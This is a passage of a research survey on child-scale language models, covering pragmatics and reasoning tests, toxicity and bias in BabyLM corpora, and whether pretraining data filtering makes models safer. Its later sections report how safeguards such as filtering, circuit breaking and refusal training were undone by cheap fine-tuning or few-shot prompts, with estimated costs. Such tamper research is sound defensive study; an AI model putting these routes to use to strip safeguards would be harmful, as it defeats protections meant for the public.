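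Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues (2025), in *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?*, tested whether child-scale models prefer answers that follow these maxims. They adapted a 1996 experiment in which children heard puppets answer a question and had to point out the one that gave the silly answer. They used GPT-4 to expand the original 25 conversations to 2,250, then edited the results to keep the vocabulary suitable for children. A model passes an item if, after the question, it gives the cooperative answer a higher probability than the uncooperative one. Unlike Dhole, the researchers averaged over the tokens in each answer, which removes the advantage of short answers.

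The tests covered four of the organisers' baseline designs at each corpus size and, for comparison, OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Maxim | Uncooperative answer | 10 million words | 100 million words | OLMo-1B | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative | "How do you prefer your tea?" "In a cup." | 48% | 58% | 76% | 58% |
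| Avoid redundancy | "My best friend is Peter. He wears clothes." | 47% | 59% | 83% | 78% |
| Be truthful | "I live on the moon." | 69% | 74% | 83% | 100% |
| Be relevant | "What games do you know?" "I know your name." | 61% | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| Be polite | "Do you like my dress?" "I hate it." | 63% | 64% | 67% | 93% |

The best child-scale model, a GPT-2 trained on 100 million words, averaged 70%. OLMo-1B averaged 79% and the children 86%.

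The models were tested on 450 items for each maxim, so their scores are far more precise than those in Dhole's test. The children's scores are much less precise because they come from eight children aged about six or seven, who each heard five conversations per maxim. The 58% for informativeness is therefore based on 40 answers and could be the result of guessing. The children also heard only the original 25 conversations and had to say which answer was odd, while the models were scored on which answer they gave a higher probability. The comparison supports the claim that school-age children are better at this than child-scale models, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of the gap.

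The maxims also differ in how much a model needs to understand. A model can reject "I live on the moon" just because people rarely say it, whatever the question. "I know your name" is an ordinary sentence that becomes odd only after a question about games. The relevance items therefore better test whether a model uses the conversation, and more text clearly helped on them. Askari and colleagues warn that common words can still affect the scores. For example, "in a cup" may score higher just because it is a frequent phrase.

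Politeness is an exception to the pattern. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 80%, well above OLMo-1B. This may be because people are more polite in conversations with children and in children's books than on the web, but nobody has tested this.

### New names and false beliefs

When young children see a dog and an unfamiliar object and hear the word "dax", they usually assume it names the unfamiliar object, because the dog already has a name. Psychologists call this mutual exclusivity. In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) looked for a similar tendency in 45 GPT-2-type models trained on about 4 million words of speech to children. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and statistical tests before training the models, so the analysis could not be chosen to favour a particular result afterwards.

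The models had to predict the next word after "there is a ball and a cup. that is a ball. this is a". Naming the ball made "ball" more probable in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the size of the model and the length of training, whereas someone who assumes that each object has one name would expect "cup". On average, "ball" became between 1.8 and 4.4 times as probable. The effect was weaker in models that predicted text better, but it never reversed.

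This result is consistent with the training text. Caregivers often repeat themselves ("That's a ball. See the ball?"), and in this corpus the nouns in the test had a 36% chance of recurring within three sentences. Only 524 of almost 900,000 sentences contained two or more of the test nouns. Models trained with pictures have shown mutual exclusivity, so text-only models may lack it because they have nothing for words to refer to. But the corpus was smaller than a child's language input, and a larger or more varied one might give a different result.

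Cacioli also included prompts that mentioned no familiar object, a check that other tests could copy. The models sometimes seemed to show mutual exclusivity with invented words, but they did so most often on these prompts, so the apparently correct answers did not come from reasoning about names.

Tests of false belief need a similar check. In the classic story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Sally should look in the basket, because she does not know that the marble has moved. A model could answer correctly by always choosing the first place mentioned, so a sound test also includes a version in which Sally watches the move and should look in the box.

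Dhole's models answered 27 and 33 of 44 false-belief questions correctly, but none of the 19 tasks is a true-belief control, so these scores are not good evidence that the models understand beliefs. Better-designed studies have used models trained on far more text. Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed two families of open models through training. Only the larger, sufficiently trained models scored above chance, and not until relatively late in pretraining. Even then, the verb "thinks" made the models more likely to attribute a false belief to characters who knew the truth.

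*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open models and found that both models and people attribute more false beliefs after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the". People were more sensitive than the models to what the character knew. Neither study tested child-scale models, but the ability appears late, so 100 million words of ordinary training are unlikely to produce it.

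### Arithmetic and multi-step reasoning

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried to teach arithmetic or multi-step reasoning to a model pretrained on child-scale text, whether by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In the 2025 reinforcement learning experiments, Padovani and colleagues rewarded suitable replies in dialogue, and the winning entry in the interaction track rewarded better stories.

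In the closest work, *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch on worked sums in Indonesian. The sums follow GASING, an Indonesian teaching method in which pupils calculate from left to right. This suits a language model better than the usual school method, which starts with the last digit, because the model has to write its answer from left to right. To add 47 and 38 with GASING, a pupil adds 4 and 3, notices that 7 and 8 make more than ten, writes 8 instead of 7, and then writes 5.

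A program turned each calculation into a series of written steps followed by the answer. The model learned only by predicting the next token, but it could use the result of each step it wrote in the next one. It got over 80% of new problems right. The researchers blocked the model's access to particular steps to see which ones it relied on. They found that it first learned to follow the written procedure and later learned to produce some intermediate results without working them out explicitly.

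This shows that a model the size of a typical BabyLM entry can learn basic arithmetic from suitable examples. It does not show that a child-scale corpus helps, because the model was not trained on one. A simple way to test that would be to train two copies of the same network on the same worked sums, one starting from random weights and the other pretrained on 100 million words of BabyLM text. Word problems would be the most informative test, since the pretrained copy should be better at understanding the question.

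Fine-tuning is probably a better first step than reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen correct solutions that the model already sometimes produces. The SYNTH models can solve some school mathematics problems, but their corpus of worked exercises is hundreds of times larger than a child-scale corpus.

### Missing knowledge or missing reasoning

A model can fail a question because it lacks a fact or because it cannot work out what follows from the facts it has. A developer can add a search system that finds missing facts and puts them in the prompt, but this does not help a model that cannot draw conclusions from what it reads.

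Most of the tests mix reasoning with world knowledge. Deciding that a wug has feathers because it is a robin requires knowing that robins have feathers and applying this to the wug. COMPS has separate questions about known and invented things, and comparing the scores could help distinguish reasoning from knowledge, but the contest reports a single average.

Restricting a test to a child's vocabulary removes one kind of missing knowledge. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on transcripts of videos from cameras that young children wore at home. They then removed every test item with a token that never occurs in the transcripts. These are the scores of their GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters:

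| Training text | Zorro (simple grammar) | COMPS | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average (142,000 tokens) | 55.2% | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| All 20 families (2.8 million tokens) | 67.1% | 50.5% | 50.1% |

Grammar scores improved with more text, but the other two scores stayed at chance even though the models had seen all the words. Unfamiliar words therefore don't fully explain these low scores. This doesn't prove that the models cannot reason, because a model hardly learns a word from one occurrence, and the relevant facts may not appear in the transcripts. The corpus is also tiny, equal to less than eight months of the speech an average child hears even if every token were a whole word. Feng and colleagues found that scores on meaning and world knowledge rose more with synthetic conversations, of which they had up to 200 million words.

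Entity Tracking is better evidence that the models lack reasoning ability. The passage contains every fact the model needs, and the words are simple, yet the models trained on 100 million words scored between 16% and 22%. The low scores for informativeness in the Gricean test support the same conclusion, since a six-year-old knows all the words and needs no special facts to see what is wrong with "In a cup".

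Some models may fail simply because they do not use the preceding sentences. Cacioli found that BabyBERTa's predictions did not change when the preceding sentences changed, because it had trained on one sentence at a time. Such a model would fail any test that spreads the relevant information over several sentences, whatever else it had learned. Stating the missing fact right before the question would be a useful control. If the score rises, the model lacked knowledge; otherwise, it either cannot reason from the fact or does not use the preceding text.

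Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that lack of practice is part of the problem. In one, a model learned almost perfectly to match words and to handle swapped roles, but remained weak at choosing between an object's old state and its new one. In others, models could learn artificial tasks of this kind from concentrated practice, but sparse examples in natural text did not reliably produce the same skill. A model could also do well on familiar items and still fail when the names were new. Yang and colleagues withdrew one promising result after discovering that the right answer did not depend on which object the question was about, so a model could score highly while ignoring the object.

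## Toxicity and bias in child-scale corpora and models

A model can repeat an insult from its training text without being able to reason, so expecting a child-scale model to be harmless means assuming that its training text is clean. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, checked the 2023 BabyLM corpus and found that it was not clean.

One study used child-scale models to research bias with less computing. Pretraining a BERT-type model takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor, so most researchers try to remove bias from finished models, which often only hides it. A child-scale model takes about 30 hours, which made it practical to change the training text and retrain from scratch.

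### What the audit found

Trhlik and colleagues compared the BabyLM corpus with a reconstruction of BERT's training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and self-published books.

| Measure | BabyLM corpus (2023) | BERT's text (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic sentences | 3.12% | 0.95% |
| Hate speech | 0.55% | 0.34% |
| US school grade needed to read it | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Words referring to men or boys | 2.07% | 1.83% |
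| Words referring to women or girls | 1.03% | 1.30% |

The BabyLM text is simple enough for children of 10 to 12, but its sentences are more than three times as likely to be toxic as those in BERT's training text. Some TinyStories also contain violence, so simple wording evidently does not guarantee suitable content. The BabyLM text mentions males twice as often as females, a larger imbalance than in BERT's.

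A large corpus can contain a lot of toxic text even if the rate is low. The average BabyLM sentence in the audit has 16 words, so at the measured rate, 100 million words contain roughly 200,000 toxic sentences. The same estimate for BERT's training text gives about 1.4 million. A child-scale model is therefore trained on fewer toxic sentences in total, but they make up a larger share of its training text.

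### How the classifiers work and what they get wrong

Trhlik and colleagues screened millions of sentences with two existing classifiers, Detoxify for toxicity and another for hate speech. Such classifiers are language models fine-tuned on online comments or posts that people have labelled. The toxicity classifier estimates the probability that a person would call a sentence toxic, and the sentence counts as toxic if that probability is above a chosen threshold.

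Online comments are quite different from household talk and film dialogue. A classifier that processes one sentence at a time might flag "I'm going to eat you up!" even when a father is saying it to a giggling toddler. Classifiers also tend to flag swearing regardless of the speaker's tone and to miss hostility that is politely worded.

Together, the two classifiers flagged 3.39% of the BabyLM sentences, which means that about half of the sentences labeled as hate speech were not labeled as toxic. Hate speech is toxic by any ordinary definition, so at least one classifier must be wrong about those sentences.

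Trhlik and colleagues read 200 of the flagged sentences to see whether the labels were too sensitive. They judged the vast majority to be toxic, containing slurs or very aggressive language. Of the three examples they print, one contains a racist slur, another is sexually explicit, and the third is much milder: "cause they don't want to look like morons too."

False alarms are unlikely to explain the difference between the corpora. Even if every toxic label in BERT's text were right, about 70% of the toxic labels in BabyLM would have to be wrong for the true rates to be equal. But the check did not cover toxic sentences that the classifiers missed, so the real rate could be higher than 3.12%.

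### Where the toxic text probably comes from

The audit does not break the results down by source. Film subtitles and recorded conversations between adults are the most likely sources of toxic language, since screenwriters write insults for adult audiences and people swear when they talk to friends. Old children's books may also contain some slurs that were common at the time. Caregivers' speech and simplified encyclopedia articles probably contain much less toxic language.

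The label "child-scale" is misleading here because it refers only to the amount of text. More than half of the 2023 corpus was transcribed speech, including subtitles, but only a small part of that speech was addressed to children. Later versions contain much more child-directed speech, so their toxicity rate may have been lower even before the organisers cleaned them.

BERT's training text is also a strict standard for comparison, because Wikipedia's editors remove insults and books contain less casual swearing than conversation does. Modern large models train mostly on web pages, so the audit does not show that BabyLM text is more toxic than what they train on. Comparing BabyLM text with a sample of web text would address that more directly.

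### How researchers measure bias

Trhlik and colleagues measured stereotypes with two tests that, like BLiMP, compare the probabilities their models assign to different texts. They did not measure how often the models produce toxic text.

CrowS-Pairs consists of sentence pairs that differ in only a word or two. A pair might contrast "The old man couldn't work the phone" with "The young man couldn't work the phone". The model gets one point if it gives the stereotypical sentence the higher probability. The score is

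S = 100 · s / n

where s is the number of points and n the number of pairs. A model with no overall preference scores 50.

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes how StereoSet gives a context with three possible continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that is meaningless. For "The mathematician was very ___", they might be "shy", "sociable" and "triangular". The bias score again depends on how often the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than its opposite. Trhlik and colleagues averaged the scores from the two tests into one bias score.

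The main weakness of this score is that a model can look fair because it hasn't learned what the words mean. A model with random weights, for example, would score about 50. A model could also score 50 by favouring stereotypes about one group and their opposites about another.

CrowS-Pairs scores are less precise for some groups than for others. According to *LLM BiasScope* (2026), 516 of the 1,508 items concern race or colour, but only 60 concern disability. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points on the whole test and 13 points on the disability items.

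*Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model can score well on both tests and still be biased. The tests agree only to a limited extent, and neither measures whether stereotypes affect what the model does when given a task. A test of behaviour might have the model sort job applications, with researchers then comparing the results for men and women. Trhlik and colleagues could not use advanced tests of this kind because child-scale models lack the comprehension they require.

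### Better models show more bias

Among nine child-scale models, the bias score rose with a performance score that combined grammar and world knowledge, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation was 0.75 for 16 standard models, including BERT, GPT-2 and versions trained on legal or scientific text.

These correlations are imprecise because they are based on so few models. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.38 to 0.96 for the child-scale models and 0.41 to 0.91 for the others. Both correlations are clearly positive, but the data cannot show that the relationship is equally strong in the two groups. Several of the models are also closely related, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

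This is probably because a model must learn what words mean and which ones tend to occur together before its outputs can favor a stereotype, and the same learning improves its performance. In a model trained from scratch, bias appeared early and then levelled off, while performance kept improving more gradually. A short training run on little text therefore seems to prevent bias only if it also leaves the model nearly useless.

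Some child-scale models had low bias scores because they had learned too little to show preferences, which weakens the case that a small training set makes a model fair. Developers should expect those scores to rise if they make the models more capable.

### Deleting toxic sentences worked better than rewriting them

Trhlik and colleagues then changed the corpus in several ways and trained a new model on each version. They used LTG-BERT, the architecture behind the 2023 winners, but made 20 passes through the text instead of the hundreds the winners made.

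| Change to the training text | Effect on bias | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the toxic sentences | Clear reduction | Slightly worse |
| Delete as many harmless sentences | Much less reduction | Equally worse |
| Have a large model rewrite the toxic sentences | Small reduction | Slightly better |
| Add a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that mentions gender | Clear reduction | Worse at first, then almost equal |
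| Duplicate as many random sentences | Small reduction | Worse |
| Randomly change the gender or race of people in the text | Larger reduction than gender-swapped copies | Slightly better |

The controls make this stronger evidence than the correlations. Deleting toxic sentences reduced bias more than deleting harmless ones, even though both hurt performance equally, so a smaller corpus or a weaker model cannot explain the whole reduction.

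The researchers used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to rewrite the toxic sentences, instructing it to remove the toxicity and keep the meaning. It failed on only a few, which they discarded. They suggest that bias fell so little because the rewritten sentences introduced Llama's own style and biases into the corpus.

Another possible explanation is that hateful sentences often mention a particular group, so deleting them also removes mentions of that group, while rewriting them keeps those mentions. If a model reads less about a group, it forms weaker associations with it, and its score moves towards 50. Random harmless sentences mention these groups less often, so deleting them does not test this explanation. A better control would delete harmless sentences that mention the same groups as the toxic ones.

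The corpus already mentions some groups rarely. Words related to Muslims make up 0.007% of it, or about 7,000 words in 100 million. Deleting even a few hundred sentences could noticeably change what a model learns about Muslims, and the change might not be an improvement.

The results on toxicity also need repeating. Trhlik and colleagues show the sizes of the changes only in graphs, and they report runs with different random seeds only for the gender-swapping experiment, where the results were consistent.

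Rewriting may still be useful for reducing toxicity. *Detoxification for LLM*, a 2026 paper, describes a method in which a large model finds and rewrites toxic passages in training text. The method made GPT-2 XL's output less toxic. The two results are compatible, because a model can presumably stop using slurs and still associate women with housework.

The last row of the table describes the most thorough change. A program cut the corpus into passages of 128 tokens, and a language model changed someone's gender or race in 85% of them. In one passage, an adult shows a child the ladybug costume that Catherine is going to wear. The model renamed her Cameron and used "he". Almost all of the changes concerned gender, so the experiment provides little evidence about racial bias.

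### Do these results apply to larger models?

Trhlik and colleagues also applied several existing bias-reduction methods to already trained models and compared how each method changed BERT and their child-scale models. The changes in BERT correlated at 0.98 with those in the LTG-BERT model trained with less compute, and at 0.80 with those in a version trained for 1,500 passes through its text.

The higher figure probably overstates how closely the cheap model matches the other. It is a canonical correlation, which weights the changes in bias and performance to make the two models look as similar as possible. With only about eight methods to compare, this can produce a high number partly by chance. The more convincing result is that the methods mostly shifted bias in the same direction in all three models.

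BERT is small and old by current standards, so the results may not hold for a modern assistant even though they agree with BERT's. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using child-scale models only to find promising methods, which researchers should then test on larger models. This is reasonable, and it may be a more practical way to improve safety than using child-scale models as products.

### Toxic replies in conversation

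The contest organisers report that the problem goes beyond the training text. Gul and colleagues, citing Salhan and colleagues, who developed ContingentChat, write that BabyLM models can produce toxic replies and hate speech, which made it hard to sustain multi-turn conversations with a teacher model.

The ContingentChat paper contains no count or example of toxic replies. It describes repetition and incoherence, and the angriest reply it prints is "Look, I'm getting so angry." Suchir Salhan is an author of both papers, so the organisers may know of results that the team did not publish. The report is credible, given what the corpus contains, but it does not state how often the problem occurs.

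A rough calculation shows why conversations of several turns would be especially vulnerable. Suppose that a model produces toxic sentences at the same rate as its training text, 3.12%, and that each sentence is independent of the others. The probability of at least one toxic sentence in a conversation where the model produces 20 is

1 − (1 − 0.0312)^20 ≈ 0.47

At the 0.95% rate of BERT's text, it would be 0.17. Sentences in a conversation are not independent, because a model that has just produced an insult is continuing a text in which people insult each other. Toxic replies would therefore probably be concentrated in fewer but worse conversations.

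### The cleaned corpora of 2026

In response, the organisers released detoxified versions of the 10-million-word and 100-million-word corpora for the 2026 contest, along with one that includes pictures. Gul and colleagues state that they followed the procedure of Trhlik and colleagues, but that study tested both deleting toxic sentences and having a model rewrite them, and the organisers do not specify which they did.

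Deletion reduced bias much more than rewriting did in the experiments. Rewriting would also add sentences generated by a large model to a corpus that people otherwise wrote or spoke, making the corpus less useful for studying how much a model can learn from human language alone.

Whichever method the organisers used, cleaning can only remove what the classifiers detect, and a sentence can be sexist without being rude. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), a paper on a contest model, notes that automated cleaning cannot guarantee the removal of bias or inappropriate content, and may also remove dialect and conversational language. If a classifier wrongly flags a dialect as rude, cleaning introduces another bias, because the model is trained on fewer examples of how some people talk.

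The contest does not test whether the cleaning worked. Its official tasks, as listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, cover grammar, knowledge, fine-tuning and human-likeness, but not toxicity or bias. Vaira and colleagues trained 20 models on the cleaned text and did not measure either. The organisers' GPT-2 baseline for 2026 has no documentation page, which is where such results might appear.

Researchers could run the missing experiment inexpensively by training one model on the 2025 corpus and another on the 2026 corpus, giving both the same openings, and counting the toxic sentences they write. About 800 sentences from each model, each from a separate prompt, would usually be enough to tell a 3% rate from a 1% rate. People should judge at least some of the sentences, because a classifier that missed certain insults in the corpus would probably miss them in the output too.

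### Text written for children

Another approach is to start with text that adults wrote and edited for children. The KidLM corpus, which Mir Tafseer Nayeem and Davood Rafiei presented in 2024, contains 50.43 million words of such text, mostly from news articles. Professional editing should keep out most slurs and explicit material, although children's news still covers wars and crimes.

Clean text does not make a model good at conversation. Salhan and colleagues, for example, added the KidLM corpus to their pretraining text, but their models could not hold a conversation. Nayeem and Rafiei, who created KidLM, used it to adapt a general model instead of training one from scratch. Adapting a model preserves much of what it can do, but may also preserve unsuitable things it learned from its original training text.

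A company building a talking toy faces the same choice. A model trained only on a child-scale corpus would converse poorly, and if that corpus were the original BabyLM text, the company could not promise parents that the toy would be polite. A general model can hold a conversation, but the company has to rely on safeguards to keep most of what the model learned in training out of its replies.

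## Whether they are safer than large models trained on filtered data

Developers who want a safe model can also use data filtering, which means removing the dangerous parts of an ordinary corpus and training a large model on the rest. Whether a child-scale model is safer than a large model trained this way depends on what "safer" means.

A model can be safe because it lacks dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, or because it does not produce harmful output, such as insults or help with a fraud. It can also be safe because training has not given it harmful aims, meaning a tendency to choose actions like deceiving its developers or avoiding being switched off. A model that is safe in one of these ways may be unsafe in another. For example, a model that knows no chemistry can still be abusive.

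### Filtering dangerous biology out of a large model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of filtering training data to limit what a model knows. The study trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, mostly from web pages. The aim was for the models to learn as little as possible of the biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. The study measured this with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on related but harmless topics.

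Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms that a Llama model had picked out of biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the corpus, stay in.
2. A small language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, checks the remaining documents and removes those that seem to contain the unwanted knowledge.

On test documents that included web pages, the word search caught 98% of the relevant ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A stricter version of the filter skips the second stage and deletes everything the search flags. Even the two-stage version added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

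The researchers gave the biology questions in two formats. In one, the model was given all four answers and picked one. In the other, it was given only the question, and its choice was the answer to which it assigned the highest probability. Guessing gives 25% in both. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge and language understanding.

| Filter | Biology, answers shown | Biology, answers not shown | General average |
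|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word search only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering did not noticeably lower the general scores. It reduced the biology scores to chance when the answer options were hidden, but when the options were shown, the filtered models kept more than half of their lead over guessing. Some of that lead may come from test-taking skill. On the original WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but similar shortcuts may still work on some of the remaining questions.

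Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, so the researchers also tried to teach their models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on the research papers behind the exam, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal signals on dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

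The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on them when the abstract was included. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied abstract. A filtered model's exam scores may therefore greatly understate what it can do with a search tool. The researchers point out, though, that a person with the same tool could find the information without the model.

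A child-scale model would almost certainly do worse on both versions of this test. Its training text contains very little biology, and the BabyLM models struggled to use even simple information in a passage, such as which box holds a key. The child-scale model is therefore the safer of the two in terms of knowledge, but it would also fail an exam on harmless biology, whereas O'Brien's models lacked most of the dangerous knowledge but kept the rest.

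Developers have begun to rely on filtering, though often for milder problems. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences for models with public weights and recommends combining it with other defences. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from a training corpus, but postpones detectors for specific harms until future versions.

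### Filtering takes more away from larger models

Deleting whole documents is wasteful, because a harmless article may contain a single dangerous paragraph. It can also miss short passages in the documents that remain. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

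A small classifier labelled each token as medical or not. In one version, the model could see the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, which worked better, a placeholder replaced them. The researchers expressed the result as a slowdown. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the computation, the slowdown is a factor of 100.

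For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology and had no measurable effect on other subjects.

The slowdown was much smaller in small models, the smallest of which had 61 million parameters, about the size of a BabyLM entry. Unfiltered models learn more medicine as they get larger, and filtered models fall further behind them. Filtering therefore makes little difference to a small model, which would have learned hardly any medicine anyway.

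The closest thing to a test on child-style text is an experiment by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models with 26 million parameters on SimpleStories, the synthetic children's stories, and left out some of its 48 topics. They measured what a model had lost with a compute ratio:

r = s(filtered) / s(full)

Here s is the training step at which an ordinary model, trained on all the stories, reached the same loss on the topic. A ratio of 1 means that nothing is missing, and 0 means that the model has learned nothing about it.

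A model that had never trained on stories about deadlines still reached a ratio of 0.65 on them, compared with an average of 0.96 on topics that stayed in the corpus. The model could evidently learn most of what it needed from the other stories, because a story about a deadline has nearly the same grammar, vocabulary and plot as a story about anything else. Deleting every violent story from a children's corpus might likewise do little to stop a model from writing violent stories.

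A more serious version of this is whether unsafe abilities can emerge from text that a filter has approved, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem. The risk seems lower for technical subjects. When Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters on realistic text, the effect of filtering again grew with model size.

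They propose an alternative to filtering, which is to train the model so that what it learns about each sensitive subject is stored mainly in a separate module. A developer can remove the module for the public and keep it for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. The method worked about as well as filtering and needs only one training run.

### Putting the knowledge back

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) is less encouraging about how long filtering lasts. It studied a different kind of model, which learns to fill in blanks in the chemical sequences of proteins. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions of other proteins. Again, the effect grew with model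 size.

They then fine-tuned the models on the missing proteins. Even the largest recovered almost completely, for $47 to $79 of computing. The models with 8 million and 35 million parameters had recovered by the first check, which would cost less than 15 cents at the same prices, though they had also lost the least.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has the right text, so the estimate excludes the cost of obtaining it. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much training, but note that the WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000 to make. For protein models, however, most of the relevant data is public.

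Results for language models and protein models differ on whether size helps a defender. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining to recover, while larger protein models needed more.

No published study appears to have tried to fine-tune dangerous or stand-in knowledge into a child-scale model and measured how much text it takes. A comparison of sizes gives some idea. In ordinary prose, 100 million words come to about 133 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 305 million tokens, which is more than twice as much. Their 305 million were two passes through the same papers, so only about 150 million were distinct, but even that is roughly the size of the child-scale corpus. (For transcripts of conversations with children, the total would be closer to 200 million.)

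Someone who can do that much fine-tuning could therefore train a child-scale model on about as much text as it was first trained on, and largely replace what it learned. If the cost is proportional to the number of parameters, the computing for a 100-million-parameter model would cost less than a dollar. All of this is an inference from the amounts of text involved. Researchers could test it directly and cheaply on a harmless subject by fine-tuning a BabyLM entry on the medical articles that Rathi and Radford used, then comparing it with a model of the same size trained on medical text from the start.

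The result might not be very alarming, because a model with 100 million parameters cannot store much, and training it on papers would probably not teach it to reason about them. People with bad intentions would do better to start from one of the many capable models that anyone can download. Tamper resistance is important for a filtered large model because its general abilities make the missing knowledge worth restoring. A child-scale model has few such abilities, so the ease of retraining it hardly matters.

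### Clean text does not guarantee harmless output

For the second meaning of "safer", removing bad text works much less well. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on versions of a web corpus that they had scored for harmfulness. They then taught the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. At that point all of them looked safe. But fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, undid much of the effect in the ordinary model. These are the shares of harmful requests that the models went along with afterwards:

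| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safe text, plus harmful text rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusing | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why things are harmful | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags on harmful passages | 8.4% |

The tags also help after training, because the software can avoid continuations that the model associates with a tag.

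The second row matters most for child-scale models. Training on only the safest text made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think it never learned to recognise harm and so could not respond to it properly. They compare their method to raising a child, who starts out sheltered but later hears about violence and injustice from adults who explain them. By that analogy, a corpus of only pleasant stories leaves out part of the model's education.

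The good results may be less robust than they appear in the table. O'Brien and colleagues tested several of these models and found that filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The filtered versions were also vulnerable to prompts containing a few examples of bad behaviour.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus varying amounts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. A lower score on this scale of 0 to 100 means less toxic output:

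| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model that had read 4chan was more toxic at first but easier to correct. Steering means shifting the model's internal signals away from toxicity while it writes. For this to work, the model needs to represent toxicity separately from other things. Li and colleagues describe how far a model fails to do this with a measure they call entanglement:

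E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all other concepts j

Each v is a direction of length 1 representing a concept inside the model. If toxicity is at right angles to every other concept, E is 0 and steering affects nothing else. If it nearly coincides with, say, informality, E is close to 1, and steering the model away from insults also makes it more formal. In a tiny artificial model, giving a rare concept more training examples lowered its entanglement. Among the real models, a simple classifier could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal signals of the one trained on 4chan.

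However, the benefit peaked at around 10% toxic text and then shrank. Strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and the toxic text improved the results of ordinary fine-tuning on good answers by less than two points.

These results seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where removing text made models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that removing text affects knowledge and propensities differently. A technical fact is precise and comes from a few documents, so a model that has not read them cannot state it. Being rude or agreeing to a bad request takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn to do it from almost any text in which people talk to each other.

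Rathi and Radford's work on refusals supports this explanation. They trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the models whose training data had medical tokens removed refused these questions about twice as often as unfiltered models, without refusing other questions noticeably more. Such a model only has to detect unfamiliar words. This method cannot work for insults, because they mostly consist of common words.

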